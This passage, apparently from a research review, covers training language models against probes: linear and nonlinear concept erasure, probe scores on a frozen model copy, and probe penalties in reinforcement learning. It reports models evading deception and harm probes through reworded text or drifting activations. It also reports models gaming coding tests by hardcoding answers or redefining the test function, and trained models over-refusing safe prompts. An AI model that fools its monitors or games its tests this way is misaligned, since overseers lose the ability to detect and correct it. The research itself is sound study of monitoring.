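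Stopping training between the phases preserves some of the benefit. With a correlation of 0.95, the best stopping point leaves reliance on the concept at 53% of its old level, with only 2% of the added loss still to recover. With no correlation, reliance would have returned to 86% by the time the loss had recovered that far. At a correlation of 0.5, the formulas give 62% reliance with 11% of the added loss remaining, which is hardly better than with no correlation. These figures assume squared loss and equal, constant learning speeds for the concept and the core features. On Waterbirds, the background always matches the bird in training, so the bird alone can restore the training accuracy. That may be why a fixed penalty still improved worst-group accuracy despite the drift.

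The model also assumes that the concept has its own direction when the projection is applied. Fel and colleagues ensure this by choosing the encoder's starting weights. A two-layer linear network trained from small random weights to predict a single number would encode everything it uses along one direction, so no projection could remove the concept alone.

Fel and colleagues show that, for a linear readout, a hard projection produces the same updates as an infinitely strong penalty on the concept's presence or on the slope along v. Finite penalties still allow some use of the old route, and many also act on the old encoding, which the projection leaves frozen.

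On Waterbirds with LEACE, the original probe still detected the background with an AUROC above 0.94 when Fel and colleagues read the activations just before the edit. With the Gradient × Input penalty, the original probe failed in DINOv2 and refitted probes dropped from 0.98 to 0.84, because the encoder partly erased the background as well as moving it. In ResNet-50, the same penalty left the background linearly readable throughout. The linear model explains why a concept can return, but it cannot predict which of these outcomes a particular penalty and network will produce.

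The model is also a weaker guide to the harmfulness runs. Fel and colleagues count the rotation of the harmfulness direction among its successful predictions, but in the model a concept is re-encoded because the task loss still rewards it. The harmfulness runs had no task loss apart from an anchor on benign text, and their attached probe loss pushed on the activations directly, so the direction could have rotated without any pressure to restore the concept.

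In a linear network, a concept can return only along another direction, where a refitted linear probe can find it. A network with nonlinear layers above the penalised layer can also use the concept in forms that no linear probe detects.

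## When re-estimation moves a concept beyond linear probes

Re-estimating a probe direction often enough can stop a concept from returning in linear form, but training may then push it into a nonlinear one. Fel and colleagues produced this outcome in a small network but saw hardly any sign of it in their fine-tuned language models. Older research on removing information from representations helps explain what linear methods leave behind, and shows how misleading a classifier's score can be during training.

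### Training against a classifier that keeps learning

Ganin and Lempitsky introduced gradient reversal in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) for models that are trained on one kind of data and used on another. A feature extractor turns the input into a vector h, which feeds both a label predictor and a domain classifier that learns to tell the two kinds of data apart. A layer between the extractor and the domain classifier passes h on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. One backward pass therefore improves the domain classifier and also changes the extractor to make that classifier less accurate. As *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) explains, the aim is to learn features that predict the label but do not differ between domains.

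The domain classifier works much like a continued probe with an attached score, except that it can be nonlinear and takes only one gradient step per model update.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes information about race from a network's representations. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the sentiment of tweets, while an adversarial classifier with one hidden layer learned to predict the author's race from the network's final state. The race labels were predicted from dialect and location, and both groups were equally common, so chance accuracy was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which suggested complete removal. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%,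 and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the network was trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier reached 63.1%.

Without an adversary, the figures for the two tasks were 64.5% and 71.5%, so adversarial training had removed part of the information. The new classifier probably outperformed the adversary because it trains on a fixed network, while the adversary always lags slightly behind a changing one. Elazar and Goldberg brought the sentiment figure down to 54.8% by using five adversaries at once, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. They also tried resetting the adversary's weights every few passes, and letting it catch up while the network ignored its gradient, but neither did any better.

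A linear probe fitted to convergence after every update largely avoids this lag, but it can still detect only linearly decodable information.

### Linear erasure

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed information from fixed vectors instead of training a network to remove it. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), fits a linear classifier and removes each vector's component along the classifier's weight vector. It then fits a new classifier to what remains, and repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

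They applied it to GloVe vectors, which represent each word by one fixed vector, to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The initial 100% was expected, because they had chosen the words by their position along the "he" minus "she" direction. The vectors had not been trained to evade a classifier, so a concept can leave a strong nonlinear trace without that pressure.

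INLP needs many rounds because it deletes the directions that detect a concept best, which can differ from the difference of means. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class averages were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the best detector's direction was (1, −0.8). Deleting that direction leaves the averages about 1.25 apart along the remaining axis, and a new classifier can use this gap. The averages become equal in one step if the difference of means is deleted instead. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

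*LEACE* (2023) explains why this works by proving that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant score if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, for a convex loss such as the hinge or logistic loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. A linear probe's average score depends only on the average activation, so if the averages are equal, every class has the same average score. Giving every example that score does at least as well as the probe.

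For a concept with two classes, the LEACE eraser is

h → h − (g·(h − μ)) Δ

where μ is the overall average activation, Δ is the difference of means and g is the best linear detector, scaled so that g·Δ = 1. The detector estimates how much of the concept each activation contains, and the eraser subtracts that amount along Δ. To remove parts of speech from the language model BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left more than chance accuracy. LEACE needed to delete only 17.

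The theorem does not cover every way of scoring a probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when texts with and without a concept have the same average score. Suppose texts without the concept all score 0, while 90% of texts with it score −1 and 10% score +9. Both averages are zero, but reversing the sign of the score gives an AUROC of 0.9.

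Other methods erase nonlinear information as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports settings in which later classifiers' accuracy dropped to near chance. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear classifier predicted gender from short biographies only 0.6 to 3.1 points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy on professions stayed above 73%. These tests cover only particular classifiers. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. It also leaves open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept in a purely nonlinear way.

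### Equal averages but different covariance

Suppose a network has to store a sign s, which is +1 for harmful texts and −1 for benign ones. It also has a feature c that is symmetric around zero and independent of s, say +1 or −1 with equal probability. Instead of storing s directly, the network stores the product q = s·c. The activation is then (c, q):

| s | c | q = s·c | c·q |
|---|---|---|---|
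| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

For each value of s, c averages zero and so does q. A linear probe with the score αc + βq + b therefore has the average score b on both harmful and benign texts, whatever α and β are. Its scores are also spread symmetrically around b in each class, so its AUROC is 0.5. Fitting the probe with a hinge or logistic loss gains nothing over setting both weights to zero. (A threshold of 1 on c + q would pick out the first row alone and classify three quarters of the texts correctly, but a convex loss doesn't reward this.)

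The classes differ in the covariance of c and q, which is +1 when s is +1 and −1 when s is −1. Harmful texts lie along one diagonal of the plane and benign texts along the other. Both classes have the same average, at the point where the diagonals cross.

A reader that has both c and q can multiply them to get s, since c·q = s·c², and c² is 1. A layer of ReLU units can do nearly the same without exact multiplication. Since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), four units are enough to compute

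|c + q| − |c − q| = 2s|c|

For c = 1 and q = −1, this gives 0 − 2 = −2, so s is −1. The average output of these units differs for each value of s, so a linear probe placed after them can detect the concept again.

A network needs no special training to produce such a code. Let a ReLU unit receive the input a + b, where b carries the concept and a some other feature. The part of its output that changes sign with the concept is

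½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)] = ½b + ¼(|a + b| − |a − b|)

Linear erasure removes the first term. The second has the sign of a·b. If a and b are independent and symmetric, this term is uncorrelated with b, so linear erasure does not remove it. Any ReLU layer that combines a concept with other features therefore already contains some of this code.

### How often the projection changes

Fel and colleagues tested whether training would use this code. Their residual network had one ReLU block below a projection and another above it, followed by a linear output. It predicted a binary label that depended on several core features and on the unwanted concept. They first trained the network without the projection. Then they deleted the concept's direction and trained for another 6,000 steps, re-estimating the deleted direction every K steps. They measured how much of the concept's variance a probe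 could explain (R², where 1 is perfect) and the network's accuracy just after they deleted a newly estimated direction. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the concept and 0.652 without it.

With re-estimation at intervals of 20 steps or more, the concept grew back between projections, and linear probes recovered it with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. Deleting the regrown direction reduced accuracy to about 0.50, because that direction overlapped with the core features.

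When re-estimation happened at least every 10 steps, linear R² stayed at or below 0.014, and someone using only linear probes would have concluded that the method had completely succeeded. But a small neural network used as a nonlinear probe reached an R² of 0.99. Accuracy stayed at 0.80 after a new deletion, so the network was using the concept as much as before but no longer depended on a linear encoding. The nonlinear part of the activations had grown from 4% to about 29% of their size.

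The linear encoding returns quickly after each projection, as the two-layer linear model predicts. The nonlinear code grows slowly at first because no later unit yet combines the right features to decode it, so strengthening it brings little benefit. But each re-estimated projection removes only the linear encoding. If re-estimation happens often enough, the nonlinear code keeps growing and eventually replaces the linear one.

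The boundary between 10 and 20 steps may not hold generally, because the sweep used one random seed. In a separate experiment on a similar task, Fel and colleagues ran five seeds with re-estimation every 20 steps. In all five, the concept first regrew linearly, and for the first 500 steps linear R² was between 0.89 and 0.98 just before each re-estimation. The networks then shifted to a nonlinear code. By step 600 to 800, every network had nearly its best possible accuracy even just after a new deletion. Linear R² later fell to between 0.12 and 0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.95 to 0.96. The same re-estimation interval can therefore appear safe in one run and fail in another, or fail only after several hundred steps.

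These runs also confirm that the code existed before training. In untrained networks with the concept's linear direction deleted, a nonlinear probe explained 94% to 95% of the concept's variance. Training strengthened the code, and the block above learned to decode it. A simple formula explained 92% to 94% of the code's variance in the trained networks: the concept times a weighted sum of the core features, divided by the length of the input.

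### Why a later nonlinear layer matters

A nonlinear probe can detect the code even when the network can't use it. Suppose the label depends on s and the rest of the network is a linear readout. Putting weight on q doesn't reduce the loss, because the average of s·q is the average of c, which is zero, so any gain on texts where c is positive is offset where c is negative. A linear readout can use the code only if an earlier layer combines q with c nonlinearly.

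Fel and colleagues checked this by removing the block above the projection. With re-estimation every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe still reached an R² of 0.93, but the network's accuracy fell to 0.50. The concept was still present, but the network could not use it, and repeated deletion had destroyed the core features along with the linear encoding. In the five-seed version of this control, the code was also much weaker, at 11% to 13% of the activations' size, compared with 27% to 29% when that block was in place.

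A successful nonlinear probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but whether the model can act on it depends on the layers above. The probe's success is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour than it may seem.

### Block 9 of the Waterbirds encoder

In the closest match from a trained model, Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to the background in Waterbirds at block 9 of the DINOv2 image encoder and left all its weights trainable. Right after the eraser, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The average activations for land and water backgrounds were equal, but their covariances pointed in different directions, as in the example with s and c. Within two layers, both the original and the refitted linear probes could predict the background again.

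The refitted linear probe's AUROC of 0.59 is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE. Skewed scores can raise AUROC above 0.5 even when the two classes have the same average score, and an eraser fitted on a limited set of images will not make those averages exactly equal on new images.

This result clearly shows that linearly erasing information in the middle of a network can leave it available to later layers. It is weaker evidence that training moved the background into a nonlinear code, because the original nonlinear probe worked as well as a refitted one. That suggests much of the nonlinear information was there before training, as it was in the GloVe vectors. Fel and colleagues claim only that the information lies in the covariance, and do not identify it as the exact code from the small network.

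They found no such code at the encoder's last layer. They attribute this to the linear readout above that layer, which could not have used such a code. But their main last-layer runs had a nonlinear readout, and the nonlinear probe still failed along with the original probe after erasure. A later nonlinear layer seems to be necessary for the code to be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the code will appear.

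The type of intervention also matters. The original probe kept working at block 9 under the penalties on dependence, which allow a linear encoding to stay and so put little pressure on the encoder to switch to another kind.

### Little sign of it in language models

In the harmfulness runs of Fel and colleagues on Mistral and Llama, a nonlinear probe had an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a refitted linear one. The gain was about the same in control runs without a harm penalty, so it probably reflects the nonlinear probe's extra flexibility rather than a change caused by training. Some of these models had trained against a probe re-estimated after every update, more often than in any of the 20-step runs where the concept became nonlinear. Frequent re-estimation is therefore evidently not enough by itself to move a concept beyond linear probes.

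This could be because a projection completely blocks the linear route at one layer, whereas a hinge penalty only pushes scores below a set level. Refitted linear probes still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers, so the linear route was never blocked. The harmfulness runs also lacked a task that rewarded the model for using the concept.

The sycophancy run comes closer on that last point because its preference data rewarded giving in. Sycophancy stayed linearly readable despite re-estimation every ten steps. But the penalty acted on dependence, so it did not prevent the model from representing sycophancy linearly either.

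It is harder to judge whether the fine-tuning runs were long enough. The nonlinear code took several hundred steps to take over in a tiny network whose weights were all trainable at a high learning rate. Most of the harmfulness measurements come after only 50 updates of low-rank adapters, at a learning rate a thousand times lower. The longest runs lasted 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, with one seed each, so a slow change could still have been too small to detect.

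Scale could make a concept more or less likely to move beyond linear probes. A large language model has many nonlinear layers that could decode a product, and attention can bring in features from other tokens. But it also has thousands of directions in which a concept can return linearly, so a nonlinear encoding may rarely be necessary.

The nonlinear probe could also miss an encoding that appears only in text the trained model writes, because it read one layer at a time on a fixed set of answers. Fel and colleagues add that a model could spread a concept over several layers or token positions, or encode it in combinations of more than two features. A closer test of the small-network result would train a language model on a task that rewards the concept, erase the concept's linear encoding every few updates, and continue for thousands of steps. Their language-model experiments do not include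 this test.

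## Scoring the text with a frozen copy of the model

A developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model instead of re-estimating the probe as training changes how the model represents the concept. The trained model generates the text, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's own activations then can't affect the score of a given text, but training can still lead the model to write text that the probe scores wrongly.

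### Why changed activations earn nothing

Each training step has four parts:

1. The trained model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The frozen copy processes each finished answer, which produces an activation for every token. It writes nothing itself.
3. The probe scores these activations, and the training code turns the scores into a reward.
4. A policy-gradient update makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. It changes only the trained model.

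In the earlier formula, the cost of a text τ was C(τ, θ), because the model in training also supplied the activations. Here it is C(τ, θ₀), where θ₀ stands for the starting weights. This cost doesn't depend on θ, so the activation term is exactly zero.

A detached score on the model's own activations also sends no gradient through the probe, but an accidental shift in those activations can still lower a harmful answer's score, which weakens the penalty in later updates. The frozen copy gives the same answer the same score throughout the run.

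The trained model's activations can still drift for other reasons, so a developer who wants to use the probe on that model afterwards has to test it there. A frozen copy with a probe on top is also in effect a reward model, and training can produce text that exploits its errors. In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments, reinforcement learning produced lies that the original probe missed. The frozen copy also lacks any knowledge the trained model gains during training. If the trained model learns a new fact and then lies about it, the copy's activations may not mark the statement as a lie.

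### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own false claims. Their four probes are small attention-based networks, not linear probes, but their method uses the frozen copy in the same way. To get labels, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check about five million claims from the starting model's answers. Gemini labelled 23% of the claims unsupported.

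One probe finds the claims in an answer and another estimates how likely each is to be false. When the estimate for a claim reaches 0.7, the model receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. The frozen copy processes the reply, and a correction or retraction probe estimates whether the reply resolved the error. This estimate is the main component of the reward.

Prasad and colleagues added quality scores so that the model couldn't earn the reward with unnatural text. They prompted the frozen copy to judge whether a reply was readable and whether it named a specific error. Unreadable replies received −0.2 and vague ones received 0, regardless of the probe's score. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the maximum reward was 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction.

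Prompting the frozen copy to judge accuracy worked much worse than using the probes. The starting model wrote 256 replies to each correctly flagged error, and the probes chose one that resolved the error 34% of the time, compared with 22% for the prompted copy. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, whereas Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000.

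After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the starting model. This includes running the probes while the model writes and choosing among 32 replies for every flagged claim. The cut has three parts, in percentage points:

- 10 from the trained model, which makes fewer false claims even without interruption
- 35 from inserting the corrections into the unfinished answer, which seems to make the model more careful in the rest of it
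- 13 from claims that the replies resolved, minus the errors they introduced

Much of this doesn't require training against a probe. The starting model reached a cut of about 31% with the same monitoring and inline corrections. Training mattered most for the replies. After training, a single reply resolved 52% of correctly flagged errors, up from 17%. The 10-point cut is a side effect, since the reward applied to the replies and not to the original answers. The trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as before, so it did not achieve this cut by saying less.

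The starting model stood by 37% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged, but the trained model stood by none, because only corrections and retractions earned a reward. In about 3% of answers with inline corrections, a mistaken reply made the rest of the answer go wrong. In one answer about a real court case, the model wrote that it did not know the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written.

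The probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. Replies selected using the reward probes resolved about 55% of flagged errors, whether the probes were applied to the trained model or the frozen copy. The monitoring probes detected 61% of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62% for the starting model.

This is a weak test, because training had changed the model very little. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and the average divergence from the starting model's output probabilities was below 0.02 per token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) similarly excludes a set of reinforcement-learning checkpoints because their activations were almost identical to the starting models', so finding that a probe still worked on them proved nothing.

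### Harmfulness with no other reward

Fel and colleagues tested the method under more optimisation pressure, using the Mistral 7B and abliterated Llama 3 8B models from the Zurich and Tübingen experiments. The score was the entire reward, and the only other training term was the KL anchor on ordinary instructions. The probe direction was the difference between the mean activations for harmful and safe answers at layer 19 of the frozen copy.

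Each token received a penalty for the harm that followed it:

G_t = z_t + γz_{t+1} + γ²z_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.5, three tokens with scores of 0, 0 and 4 receive penalties of 1, 2 and 4. The tokens leading up to the harmful one are therefore penalised too, but less the further back they are.

Each run lasted 50 updates, with 32 harmful prompts per update. Fel and colleagues considered only checkpoints that kept 95% of the starting utility and answered at least 80% of a set of safe XSTest prompts, and from each run they took the one with the lowest harmfulness on JailbreakBench. The frozen-copy reward reduced harmfulness from about 0.7 to 0.01 on both models. The attached loss with a re-estimated probe reduced it to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama.

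The table shows harmfulness on ClearHarm and the share of safe prompts answered in part of XSTest. Neither was used to select checkpoints. The AUROC measures the original probe's performance on the trained model.

| Training signal | Mistral: harm | Mistral: safe answered | Mistral: AUROC | Llama: harm | Llama: safe answered | Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
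| Re-estimated probe, attached | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Difference of means on own activations, detached | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 | 0.02 | 73% | 0.85 |
| Difference of means on frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

Fel and colleagues ran each setting with one seed and tuned more settings for the rewards than for the attached loss. The extra tuning favours the rewards somewhat, but the gap is too consistent for tuning to explain. The frozen-copy reward met both requirements with harmfulness of at most 0.09 at every strength from 0.25 to 4 on Mistral and from 0.25 to 3 on Llama. No strength of the attached loss met both requirements with harmfulness below 0.15.

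The frozen copy explains only part of these results, because a detached score on the model's own activations, with the difference of means re-estimated after every update, reduced harm just as much and protected the original probe just as well. The frozen copy is simpler because it requires no re-estimation, and Llama answered more safe prompts when trained with it. It showed no other clear advantage over 50 updates.

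The choice of direction mattered more. Fel and colleagues forced answers to JailbreakBench prompts to begin compliantly. Mistral and Llama models trained with the difference of means then scored 0.04 and 0.02, while those trained with linear probes or a polytope reading the same frozen copy scored between 0.31 and 0.44. This may be because a trained probe subtracts other features to detect harm more reliably, which lets a model lower the probe's score by changing those features in the text. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

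Short credit horizons also worked best. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) tokens, so γ = 0.9 spreads blame over about ten tokens and γ = 0.99 over about a hundred. Median harmfulness after a forced opening was 0.05 to 0.12 with a horizon of one or two tokens, and 0.33 to 0.47 with a horizon of a hundred. Fel and colleagues suggest that a long horizon spreads blame over the whole opening, including the forced words, instead of concentrating it where the model could have changed course.

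### What breaks the original probe

The attached and detached runs in the table differ in both probe direction and gradients, so comparing them can't show which difference damaged the original probe. Two further comparisons separate the effects of these differences.

In one experiment, Fel and colleagues used the linear probe from the attached runs as a reward instead of training through it. The original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 after training through the probe. In the other experiment, they started with a loss computed with the frozen copy, whose gradient reached the trained model only through that model's token probabilities. They added the original probe's hinge loss on the trained model's own activations to this loss. With the hinge added, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama.

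The added hinge also increases the total pressure on the model, and each comparison uses only one seed. But given these comparisons and the Countdown result, the direct gradient is the most likely cause of the damage.

Rotation of the concept direction is not enough to make a probe fail. Training with the frozen-copy reward rotated Mistral's difference of means by about 50 degrees, close to the 62 degrees under attached training, yet the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also reports that probes keep working after rotation, in models trained on another model's outputs.

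A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the difference of means is (2, 0) and the original probe reads the first coordinate. If training adds a second component, the difference becomes (2, 2.4), a rotation of 50 degrees. Harmful texts still score 2 points above safe ones on average, so the original probe works as well as before if the noise along the first coordinate hasn't changed. If training had instead shrunk the first component to 0.2, the probe would have lost nearly all of its signal. The probe depends on the separation that remains along w, which can't be determined from the angle alone.

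Attached training also damaged the original probes at other layers, from about layer 6 upwards, because its gradient passes through all the layers below the probe. Moving the monitor to a nearby layer would therefore not have helped. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original layer-19 probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

The activations also grew longer. Fel and colleagues excluded a token from every training term if its layer-19 activation was more than twice as long as the starting model's median. Attached training eventually pushed tokens past this limit, where the hinge loss could no longer correct them, so the loss could be low simply because tokens had passed the limit. With the frozen-copy reward, Llama's activations stayed within 3% of their original length, and the original probes stayed within 0.03 of a control run at every layer. Mistral's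 probes lost more in the last few layers.

### The pressure moves to the text

Models trained with the frozen copy gave fewer harmful answers but refused more safe prompts. At the selected checkpoints, they refused 14% to 20% of the safe prompts used for selection, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained with the attached loss. These figures understate the refusal rate because the selection rule required checkpoints to answer at least 80% of those prompts. On the other safe prompts, Llama left 19% unanswered and Mistral left 33%.

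In longer runs, the text deteriorated. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01 and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86. But answers to harmful prompts had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. Asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral replied in part, "I am not a lawyer and I strongly condemn any illegal activities." The models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts.

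The training objective did not discourage moralising, because the frozen copy gives it a low harm score and the KL anchor covers answers to ordinary instructions but not to harmful requests. Fel and colleagues conclude that a KL or length constraint is needed to limit the pressure on the text. Prasad and colleagues had included such limits from the start: a KL penalty on the replies and the checks for readable, specific text.

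Optimising text against a frozen copy can work. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used one to discard attempts in which a model keeps reasoning after it could already give the right answer. On programming problems, a GPT-4.1 judge that never saw the probe's scores rated 73% of the trained model's reasoning as free of such padding, compared with 49% for ordinary training. The original probe separated padded from unpadded attempts perfectly, both before and after training. It had reached only 0.928 on held-out examples when first fitted, so the later test was probably easier.

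### Training a model to write useful tasks

The text can also become narrow while each piece looks fine. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained models to write exercises for another model, the solver. An exercise is useful for training if the solver succeeds only some of the time, which they defined for maths and code puzzles as one to three successes in eight attempts. Measuring this during training is slow, especially for software repairs, where a single attempt can take tens of minutes.

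Wolf and colleagues ran the solver once on a collection of exercises and fitted a probe to predict which were useful. During training, a frozen copy of the task generator processed each new exercise, and the probe's score was the reward, with a fixed penalty for invalid exercises. They evaluated the trained generator by running the real solver.

Rewarding the generator with a probe raised the share of useful code puzzles from 10.1% to 20.0% for the smaller of two solvers, and from 5.3% to 12.6% for the larger. Rewarding it with the solver's actual results reached only 14.0% with the smaller solver, and used 53,700 solver attempts, compared with 22,600 for the probe's labels. The probes were poor classifiers, with balanced accuracies between 0.59 and 0.66, but a reward only has to be right on average over many comparisons.

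In the software task, the generator inserted bugs into real code for the solver to repair. On unfamiliar repositories, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8% (6 of 61) to 19.6% (29 of 148), but the samples were small and came from one run. The share that the solver never repaired also rose, from 18% to 61%. The generator had learned to make bugs harder more than it had learned to make them useful.

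An accurate probe can still be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to every output, because policy-gradient updates depend on differences between scores. In versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation, trivial differences would drive the updates instead. Wolf and colleagues therefore measured how much the reward varied over 512 exercises from the generator before they trained it.

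Across 12 probes, higher variance went with a larger gain in reward during a short training run (correlation 0.74). Most of that correlation came from the difference between maths and code. Among the six maths probes, the correlation was 0.95, but among the six code probes, which all had high variance, it was −0.20. The variance also includes the effect of the penalty for invalid exercises. About a third of the starting generator's code puzzles were invalid, against 3% of its maths problems, so some of the variance may come from the penalty rather than the probe. The check can be used to rule out a nearly constant reward, but not to pick the best of several good probes.

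With the smaller solver, the generator narrowed to code puzzles about sorting and ordering, and the most common topic's share rose from 32% to 74%. Taking the lower score of two probes reduced this only to 69%. It worked better to train a second probe to reject valid puzzles that the original probe had wrongly scored as useful, and again take the lower score. The most common topic's share fell back to 32%, and 15.3% of the puzzles were useful. With the second probe alone, the generator wrote trivial text-manipulation puzzles, only 1.8% of which were useful.

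### The cost of a second reader

Scoring with a frozen copy takes one extra forward pass per text, but no backward pass. Parekh and Goyal measured about 319 milliseconds to score one programming attempt, compared with 533 for the trained model's forward and backward pass on the same attempt. If training uses low-rank adapters, the copy needs little extra memory, because switching the adapters off restores the starting model. Many reinforcement-learning set-ups already run the starting model on the same text to compute a KL penalty, and the probe could reuse those activations.

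It is hard to tell when a probe on the frozen copy has become unreliable. Developers usually fit the probe on text from the starting model, and fine-tuning makes the new text differ from it. The frozen copy's activations on this unfamiliar text may not mean what they meant on the labelled examples, and the probe's score does not indicate when this happens.

Some mismatch between the reader and the generator is evidently tolerable. Wolf and colleagues kept the Qwen3.5-4B reader and its probe but trained a Mistral 7B generator instead. The generator's share of useful maths problems rose from 7.4% to 26.4%, although the problems became less varied, and its share of useful code puzzles rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. A generator from Microsoft's Phi family improved less on the code puzzles. These runs show that a frozen reader can work on another model's text at first, but they were too short to show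 whether it stays accurate as training continues.

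## Probe penalties in reinforcement learning: strength, errors and filtering

A developer can run the probe on the trained model's own activations and subtract a penalty from the reward, which avoids the need for a second model to read the outputs. The probe's score can still fall while the bad behaviour continues, even though no gradient passes through it. The outcome depends on how often the probe misses the behaviour, whether its misses follow a pattern the model can learn to exploit, how large the penalty is, and how strong the KL regularisation is. Researchers disagree about whether such a penalty also shifts the activations in ways that make the probe less accurate.

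### Two routes to a low score

Suppose cheating answers get lower probe scores at the end of training than at the start. The text may have changed, because the model has found kinds of cheating answer that the starting model's probe already mistook for honest ones. Or the activations may have changed, so that the same text now gets a lower score. Running the starting model over the final answers separates the two:

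s_θ(τ) = s₀(τ) + [ s_θ(τ) − s₀(τ) ]

Here s_θ(τ) is the probe's score when the trained model reads the text τ, and s₀(τ) is its score when the starting model reads the same text. A fall in s₀ over the run can only come from changes in the text. The bracketed term is the representation drift.

For example, suppose the average probe score of cheating answers falls from 0.70 to 0.20, and the final answers score 0.45 when run through the starting model. Changes in the text account for 0.25 of the fall, and drift accounts for the other 0.25.

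Drift is the more worrying of the two because reading the answers doesn't reveal it, and it may also affect other tools that read the activations. But ordinary training causes drift too, so a negative figure doesn't show that the penalty was responsible.

### Two coding tasks with a loophole

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues trained four models to write Python functions. The models could see the test used to score each answer, and a length penalty favoured short code, so hardcoding the expected result earned more reward than solving the problem. A deception probe's score also reduced the reward.

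Some of the resulting models were honest. Others hardcoded the result and wrote text that got a low probe score even on the starting model's activations, typically by presenting the shortcut as acceptable. Taufeeque and colleagues call this an obfuscated policy. They call it obfuscated activations when the text would still trigger the probe on the starting model but no longer does on the trained one.

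A larger probe penalty and a stronger KL anchor each made training much more likely to produce an honest model, for all four starting models. When both were strong enough, the honest models passed the full set of tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat. The anchor helps because hardcoded answers and contorted justifications are improbable under the starting model.

Retraining the probes on current activations during the run changed the mix of outcomes very little. This would be expected if the evasion happened mainly through changes in the text, because retraining mainly corrects for shifts in the activations.

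Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used harder programming problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Qwen3-4B could solve about 20% of them at the start. An answer earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. The prompt names the function that runs the tests, and a model can cheat by defining its own version of that function. They ran each setting with ten seeds for 400 GRPO steps. A run counts as cheating if cheating answers come to outnumber correct ones, or if the share of correct answers falls below half its starting level.

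Wong and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, in which a small neural network computes features for each token and an attention layer combines them into one score between 0 and 1 for the whole answer. In early tests, logistic probes on the average or last activation were very sensitive to length, and models evaded them easily as answers grew longer. They trained the attention-based probe on general examples of deception, not on this task, and set the penalty at 3, equal to the reward for passing the tests.

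Most of the penalised runs still ended in cheating, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training. Evasion through text came first, and drift followed only after cheating had become the dominant behaviour. Drift lowered scores by 0.24 on average (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

A probe trained on cheating answers from three earlier runs of the same task did much better at suppressing cheating. When Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs with the same seeds and the new probe, none of them ended in cheating and the activations did not drift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but drift lowered its scores by 0.32. Suppressing the behaviour therefore didn't protect the probe. (The comparison rests on three runs with the old seeds, and a developer cannot normally rehearse a run in order to build a probe for it.)

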